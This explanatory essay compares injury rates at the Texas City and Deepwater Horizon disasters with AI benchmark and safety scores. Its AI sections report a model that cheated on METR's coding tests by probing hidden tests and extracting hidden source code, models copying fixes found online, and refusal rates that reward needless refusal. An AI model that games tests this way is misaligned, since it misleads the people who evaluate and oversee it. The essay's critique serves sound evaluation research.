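The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time workers put in each year. A firm with 3 injuries in 350,000 hours has a rate of 1.7.

Firms have used the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) as their main measure of safety for nearly 50 years. They use it to compare themselves with competitors, choose contractors and judge managers, according to *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020). It can also affect insurance premiums. Part of the appeal is that every firm works from the same definition, so a client can easily defend turning down a contractor with a high rate.

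The rate doesn't measure severity. A cut that needs four stitches counts as much as an injury that ends a career, and a near miss that could have killed 20 people doesn't count at all. The official American rate also leaves out deaths. The oil company BP included them in its own version, but counted each death as one injury. At a site where people work 4 million hours a year, three deaths would raise BP's rate by only 0.15.

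Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from hazards such as falls, cuts and vehicles. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials. Handrails and gloves help prevent falls and cuts but do nothing about a corroded pipe, so a plant can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety.

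### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed fifteen contractors working in and around nearby trailers and injured another 180 people.

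The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official report on the explosion at a BP refinery, found that the refinery's recordable injury rate had been a third of the industry average. In July 2004 its managers told the visiting head of BP's refining business that the rate was the "best ever". The refinery's bonus scheme gave costs a weight of 50 per cent and safety 10 per cent, and in 2003–04 its only safety measure was the injury rate. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year had begun with safety performance that "may be the best ever".

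The same managers had plenty of evidence of process danger:

- Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.
- In March 2004 a pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30m of damage. An inspector had recommended examining the piping the year before, but nobody did.
- The vent stack had already had eight serious releases of flammable material.
- By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions that its investigations of process incidents had called for.
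- In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed the staff reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".
- The refinery's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

BP's vice-president for refining safety told the investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This is the best evidence that the injury rate affected a decision, but he said it after the disaster, when he had a reason to show that executives had looked at safety data. Cost pressure also discouraged intervention, since BP's refining leadership had asked for a 25 per cent budget cut for 2005. Two senior executives heard the survey's main findings in February, so they had been told about the danger, but the injury rate gave them a reason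 to think that things were getting better.

A 2004 report to BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety but left out the refinery's three major accidents and three deaths that year.

The federal workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had known about the problem for longer. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures. It promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when deciding where to send inspectors. But between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process-safety inspections at any oil refinery. The Board thought this was partly due to OSHA's focus on sites with high injury rates, along with a shortage of trained inspectors.

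### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

When the Deepwater Horizon's well blew out on 20 April 2010, company executives were on board, partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that caused lost working time (Insurance Journal, 2012). The same article reported that contractors at Texas City had returned from a lunch honouring their own injury record just before the explosion there.

BP, which was in charge of the well, had announced that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) adds that BP's recent drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico was "reportedly excellent". BP is so large that chance is unlikely to explain a 75 per cent fall over a decade. Some of the fall may reflect changes in reporting, but many workers probably did avoid injury. Even so, injury and spill rates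 give very little information about whether a well will blow out.

Transocean, the contractor that ran the rig, relied mainly on two safety measures, including the recordable rate, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012). The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concluded that Transocean's bonuses were "insufficiently focused" on process safety and that BP's individual performance plans lacked measures of it.

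There had been warning signs here too. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported that on 8 March 2010, fluid from the surrounding rock flowed into the well for 33 minutes before anyone noticed. Such an inflow, called a kick, can become a blowout if the crew doesn't stop it. The companies had also failed to share all the lessons of a near miss the previous December. In 2012 the Board criticised the companies, though not over personal safety, and Transocean replied that it was gratified by the recognition of its commitment to personal safety.

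The warnings before the Deepwater Horizon blowout look clearer in hindsight than they did then. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46 per cent of the crew members questioned thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the reviewers also judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies* reports the Board's view that better process measures might have exposed failings such as poor hazard assessment. They might have done so months earlier, but on the day of the blowout the crew had a direct measure of the danger, the pressure in the drill pipe, and explained it away.

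### How much of an injury rate is chance?

The injury rate is also a shaky measure of personal safety at a single site. Suppose a plant's 500 workers have 5 injuries in a million hours, a rate of 1.0. If injuries are independent and equally likely in every hour, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* injuries is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

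The 95 per cent interval contains the values of *m* that are reasonably compatible with the 5 injuries. If *m* were 1.6, the lower end, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of 5 or more injuries, and if it were 11.7, the upper end, the same chance of 5 or fewer. Dividing both ends by five gives injury rates, so the plant's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3.

If the true rate stayed at exactly 1.0, the plant would have 2 injuries or fewer in 12 per cent of years, and 8 or more in 13 per cent. So in about one year in four, the reported rate would be either 0.4 or lower, or 1.6 or higher. A manager might receive a bonus for a low rate and a reprimand for a high one, though the plant was equally safe in both years. Real improvements are also easy to miss. If the plant halved its true rate, there would still be a 23 per cent chance that the next year's count was no lower.

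Injuries aren't fully independent, because one accident can hurt several people and a tired crew may have several accidents in a month. This probably makes the yearly figures even more erratic than the formula implies.

Hallowell and colleagues compare two imaginary contractors. The first has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and the second has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. A client would probably hire the second, but the researchers call the two records statistically indistinguishable because one confidence interval lies inside the other. That test isn't reliable in general, but a direct comparison supports their conclusion here, since two equally safe firms would show a gap this large about one time in five. They also calculate that a firm would need about 300 million hours, or 150,000 people working for a year, to estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

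### What a clean record can prove

Many sites report no serious accidents, and the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on how high their accident rate could still be. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence.

1. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n.
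2. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is the *p* for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If operators have started a unit 20 times without an explosion, the chance of an explosion at each startup could still be as high as 15 per cent, or 14 per cent by the exact formula. It is probably far lower, but evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the unit's design or the record of similar units. To show from the record alone that fewer than one startup in 10,000 ends in an explosion, the operators would need 30,000 startups without an explosion.

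The rule also applies to injuries. If a contractor's 50 workers have no injuries in a year, or 100,000 hours of work, its true injury rate could still be as high as 6.0. That is above the average for American construction, which was below 4 in the figures Hallowell and colleagues used.

The limit holds only for the conditions the trials sampled. By the day of the Texas City explosion, the operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Managers knew that some instruments were faulty, and contractors occupied trailers as close as 121 feet to the vent. Startups with a rested crew, working gauges and no one nearby would have provided little evidence about the risk of the startup that day.

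Counting near misses would have been far more informative than counting explosions. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. The computer system had recorded these levels, but managers did not review them.

### Do injury rates predict deaths?

Firms often treat a falling injury rate as a sign that deaths will become rarer too. The idea goes back to the "safety pyramid" of H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents. The assumption is that minor and serious accidents have the same causes and occur in a fixed ratio, so preventing the minor ones should also prevent the serious ones.

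Hallowell and colleagues analysed monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction organisations over 15 years. They fitted statistical models to each organisation's record to check how well its past injury rate predicted its later one. Between 96 and 98 per cent of the variation in the injury rate was random, and the past rate predicted the later one reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They found no discernible link between the injury rate and deaths.

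The report says the dataset covers 3.26 trillion working hours. Ten firms would need about 109 million full-time workers between them to reach that total in 15 years, so the figure should probably be 3.26 billion. An error like this in the write-up wouldn't affect the percentages, but it is a reason to doubt how carefully the report was checked.

"Random" here means the models couldn't predict the variation. It doesn't mean that injuries have no causes or that guardrails don't work. Much of the result also follows from the Poisson arithmetic, since a firm's monthly count is usually small. The finding about deaths is more important but less certain. Deaths are so rare that a weak link with the injury rate would be hard to detect, so Hallowell and colleagues go too far when they say their result "debunks" the use of the rate as a stand-in for the risk of the worst accidents. Still, a firm that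 takes reassurance from the rate needs evidence of a link, and the researchers found none in a large dataset.

ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the paper excited safety professionals who already felt the obsession with the rate had gone too far. But its findings may not apply to refineries, because the study covered construction work and counted deaths, and didn't test whether injury rates predict explosions. Texas City and Deepwater Horizon are more direct evidence on that question, but they are only two cases, and investigators studied them because they ended in disaster.

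### Would leading indicators do better?

The usual reply is that firms should watch leading indicators, which show whether the work that prevents accidents is getting done. An example is the share of equipment inspections completed on time. Lagging indicators, such as injuries and leaks, count things that have already gone wrong. The Chemical Safety Board gave examples of both for personal and process safety, which can be grouped like this:

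| | Lagging | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Recordable injury rate, days away from work | Refresher training on time, number of observations of workers' behaviour |
| Process safety | Releases of oil or gas, number of kicks | Frequency of inspections, completion of process-safety actions |

A leading indicator can still measure the wrong danger. In 2004 the Texas City refinery recorded 48,000 observations of how safely people were working. The observations rarely covered equipment or management, so even far more of them would probably have missed the faulty gauge on the tower.

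The refinery's most striking warning was a lagging indicator, the rise in losses of containment from 399 to 607. If the true rate had been constant, the difference between the two yearly counts would have a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 399 + 607). The actual increase was 208, more than six times as large. The evidence isn't quite that strong, because leaks may come in clusters and staff may have become better at reporting them, but it is much stronger than a change of two or three injuries. Leaks are useful as a measure because they are common and belong to the same chain of events as an explosion. Those two properties seem to matter more than whether a measure is leading or lagging.

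Managers can act on leading indicators before anything leaks. The refinery's completion rate for process-safety actions fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, against a goal of 90 per cent, which was a fair warning that protective work was slipping.

The same figure shows how a leading indicator can go wrong. The refinery's process-safety manager said that the completion rate had fallen since 2003, when the refinery dropped it from the bonus formula. Perhaps staff had been doing useful work for the money and then stopped. Or perhaps some of the 95 per cent had never been real. The Board found a habit of ticking boxes for work that no one had done:

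- Staff signed off the analysis of where to put the trailers without a significant study of the hazards.
- They ticked critical steps in the startup procedure that they hadn't carried out.
- They marked an out-of-date version of the procedure as current.

The trailer analysis is a good example of what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness, since it gave people confidence but no information about the danger.

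Research offers less support for leading indicators than their popularity suggests. Hallowell and colleagues point out that several studies validating these indicators, including some of their own, used the recordable injury rate as the outcome. Those studies show at most that an indicator predicts recordable injuries, most of which are minor. Accident investigations can't supply the missing evidence, because they find overdue maintenance at plants that exploded but don't count the plants with equally long backlogs that didn't explode. CSRA, the research alliance that produced the 2020 study, has since proposed replacements for the rate. Its *Alternatives to TRIR* lists them, including a measure that weights injuries by severity and assessments of the safeguards against high-energy hazards. Tests of these replacements would be more convincing if they were done by researchers who had no part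 in devising them.

People can manipulate lagging measures too. Exponent (2023), a consultancy, lists underreporting and "case management" among the faults of the injury rate. Case management can include steering an injured worker towards first aid so that the injury doesn't have to be recorded. At Texas City, three of the eight earlier releases from the vent stack never appeared in any BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. The 2005 safety plan said that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The true number of leaks in 2004 may therefore have been higher than 607, and a bonus for reducing leaks could have lowered the reported number without reducing the actual number.

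## What does an AI benchmark score show about a model?

AI developers test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the share it gets right. Unlike an injury rate, which counts events that happen during ordinary work, the score counts results from a test the developers set up. A score of 80 per cent may be accurate for those tasks, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model can write software without supervision.

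A published score depends on a series of decisions:

1. The benchmark's designers choose tasks to represent an ability.
2. A harness, the software that runs the model, gives it each task along with instructions and perhaps some tools, and records its answer.
3. An answer key, a set of automatic tests or another AI model marks the answer.
4. The evaluators decide how to count crashes, blank answers and cheating, and combine the marks.
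5. The developer, or the operator of a public ranking, decides which results to publish.

A mistake at any step can make the score too high or too low, and either error can cause false confidence. A company may give the model work it can't do because its score was inflated, or people may conclude from a score that is too low that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

### One model, three time horizons

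In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

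Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

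| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

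A simplified calculation shows why those long tasks matter. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks. A logistic (S-shaped) curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, falls to 50 per cent at about 19 hours. If a different scoring rule raises the eight-hour figure to 70 per cent, the curve becomes flatter and doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 210 hours, an extrapolation far beyond any task the model attempted.

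METR considered none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This is a reasonable fallback, but a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it, and the other scores came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

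METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have seen less cheating. But opportunities to cheat are common. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have found weaknesses in well-known benchmarks that a model could exploit to get a high score.

### What the tasks sample

A benchmark score can mislead even without cheating if the tasks represent the ability badly. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

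About 39 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on tasks that were easy to obtain. Their example is the AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on the exam and still fail on similar problems with larger numbers.

Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, it is easy to mistake noise for a real difference. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes running one model with different prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but Epoch AI found the differences were not statistically significant. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a score of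 77 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless reported the spread as an effect of the settings.

Bean and colleagues' review stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

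*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, both used by psychologists since the 1950s. Convergent validity means that models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on others. Discriminant validity means that mathematics scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities. The second check is needed because a generally stronger model tends to do better at everything, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if neither measures mathematics in particular.

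SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI coding, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Most would take a human engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI. The model gets a description of a real problem and the code from before it was fixed, and automatic tests check whether its change works. A more direct way to judge the work is to ask the people who would use it.

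In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the approval rate for the models' changes was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

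This doesn't mean a quarter of the code was useless, because the maintainers could ask for changes over poor code quality, and a human contributor would normally revise the work and resubmit it. But a manager who reads the benchmark score as the share of work ready to use would expect too much.

### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained many faulty problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

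In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the problem correctly but gave its function another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

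The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were chosen because a strong model had trouble with them. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The figure comes to 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. It does show that faults are concentrated among the problems models fail, so the last few points on a benchmark may reflect its errors more than the models' abilities.

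OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Human engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24 per cent.

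Some tests in SWE-bench Pro rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above about 73 per cent by the agents' count, or 66 per cent by the engineers'. The model that scored 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents counted as broken. It may have passed weak tests with incomplete work, guessed what the strict tests required, or already had the answers.

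Errors in an answer key mostly make models look worse. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. Its publisher, Epoch AI, corrected it in June 2026, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, which together make up 42 per cent of the original 350. Scores rose after the correction, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so the old version had understated the models' mathematical ability.

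### Answers the model has seen before

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, usually raises scores. The risk is high for SWE-bench Verified because its problems and their solutions come from public code. In its February audit, OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to test for memorized content. All three reproduced the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

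This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. It can also be hard to separate contamination from ordinary knowledge. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web software involved, had added this setting in about version 4.1. An engineer who knew Django well might have remembered that too.

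After the audit, one of SWE-bench's creators pointed out on Hacker News that the top score had reached 93.9 per cent and that weaker models still had room to improve. A model that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent, so the leading model must have passed about 50 problems that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Either the reviewers were too pessimistic or the model had information that the problem descriptions lacked, and the score alone can't show which.

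A model can also look up the answer during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes an experiment that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, ran on SWE-bench Pro. In 63 per cent of its successful attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

The score fell by less than one might expect from the 63 per cent. Looked-up answers accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points without them, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Cursor sells a competing model, though that model's score fell by a similar amount. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes in this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly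 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Contamination is difficult to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect it. They argue from this and from the faults in SWE-bench Verified that high scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. The point about contamination is fair, but tests that reject correct solutions make a model's score too low, so those faults don't support the claim that models are worse than they look.

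### The same model in a different harness

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same day for the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
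| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its own earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning setting did. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

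Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's score. But Sol had been held back too, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its scores.

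Both of Astra's scores are accurate, but they serve different purposes. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the best available product to find out what a model can do. Testing whether a model has a dangerous ability requires the second kind of result, because a person misusing the model could choose the better harness.

Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Companies also publicize gains smaller than these, and a reader can't interpret a gain of a few points without knowing whether the harness stayed the same.

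A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. The Decoder's article on broken benchmarks reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80 per cent on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and below 40 per cent through others. Some hosts returned blank or cut-off answers, or refused requests when traffic was heavy, and Epoch AI counted these failures as wrong answers. It did so to compare the hosts, but it normally clears up such errors before publishing a score.

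### Publishing the best of several scores

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions privately on the site before releasing Llama 4.

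A company that publishes the best of 27 scores will usually publish a lucky one. To show that luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the gap was noise because the two scores' margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from this noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest score among 27 identical copies of a model would be about 20 points too high on average.

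Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested large gains from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. The lower figure makes sense because more votes mean less noise.

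On this scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 per cent of votes against the other model. This slight difference in quality is enough to move a model several places up the ranking. Arena also pointed out that the effect of luck on a score fades as new votes arrive after release. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena promised to mark the score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

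Even with fresh votes, if the private versions really differ, the company can find the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this useful, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. How much it helps other users depends on how well the voters' tastes match their needs. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on questions from the site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to its ranking.

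Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 on Arena's site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", Arena said in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Anyone who chose the ordinary Llama 4 because of that version's score was relying on a test of a different model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. It proposes publishing every score, including those of private versions, so that readers could allow for the number of attempts. The "provisional" label only partly lets them do this.

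### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says he wants to know why they have driven progress despite their faults. One reason he gives is that rankings can be reliable even when the scores are wrong.

A flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly if the fault affects every model in roughly the same way, as in Wahi's example of adding a constant to every score. If a faulty answer key removes a fifth of every model's marks, two models that should score 50 and 40 per cent will score 40 and 32, and the better one will still rank first. The correction of FrontierMath fits this pattern, since it raised scores but left the ranking broadly similar. Researchers who only want to know which of two training methods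 works better can therefore learn something from a flawed test.

Rankings are less reliable when a fault helps some models more than others. A model that has seen the answers has an advantage over one that hasn't, and changing the harness affected Kimi K2 Thinking's score more than GPT-5's. GPT-5.6 Sol's rank also depended on how METR treated cheating. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer pointed out, but it would have appeared far ahead of Opus 4.6 if METR had counted cheating as success.

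METR could not have answered its main question from a correct ranking either. It wanted to know whether Sol could fully automate AI research, and whether it had reached the "Critical" level of self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Both depend on what Sol can do, regardless of how its competitors perform. A model could rank first and be well below the threshold, or rank third and be above it.

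## What does an AI safety score show about a model?

Developers also test their models for danger and use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

Some of these tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it helps with harmful requests, and a high score is reassuring. Others measure what it could do in the wrong hands, such as plan a cyberattack, and a low score is reassuring. To get from either kind of score to "safe to release", a developer has to assume that:

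1. the test measures the harm that people care about;
2. the result carries over from the test to real use;
3. the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it;
4. the remaining risk, with safeguards in place, is small enough to accept.

The score is not evidence for any of these assumptions. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

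### What a refusal rate leaves out

Many safety tests give a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. The refusal rate is easy to collect and understand, but refusing isn't always safe. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused all of them could score very well while leaving a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Anthropic also thinks a flat refusal is rarely right in biology or cybersecurity, where a model should help with legitimate work but withhold the operational details that would make harm easier.

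The company's remedy is to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Making the model refuse more is the easiest way to improve the first figure, but it won't improve the second. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also advises outside researchers to measure both.

Most refusal tests also stop after one message. Suppose a model replies appropriately to 99 per cent of messages, and its errors are independent. In a conversation of 20 messages, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Anthropic warns that people can draw harmful information out of a model gradually, so later replies may be worse than the first, which would make the real figure higher.

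A refusal rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. For each kind of request, they suggest multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by that kind's share of real queries. Their example combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with figures from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

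| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests among all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Yu and colleagues print different results for the bottom two rows, but those results don't match the paper's own inputs and look roughly swapped. The refusal rates differ by at most 18 points, but the final frequencies differ by a factor of about 800.

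This calculation assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble those people actually make. It also ignores severity. One failure with a person at risk of self-harm may matter more than hundreds of failures in another row. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

If safety were a single quality, averaging several benchmarks would give a better estimate of it than any one of them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

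1. They collected answers from 192 language models to about 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.
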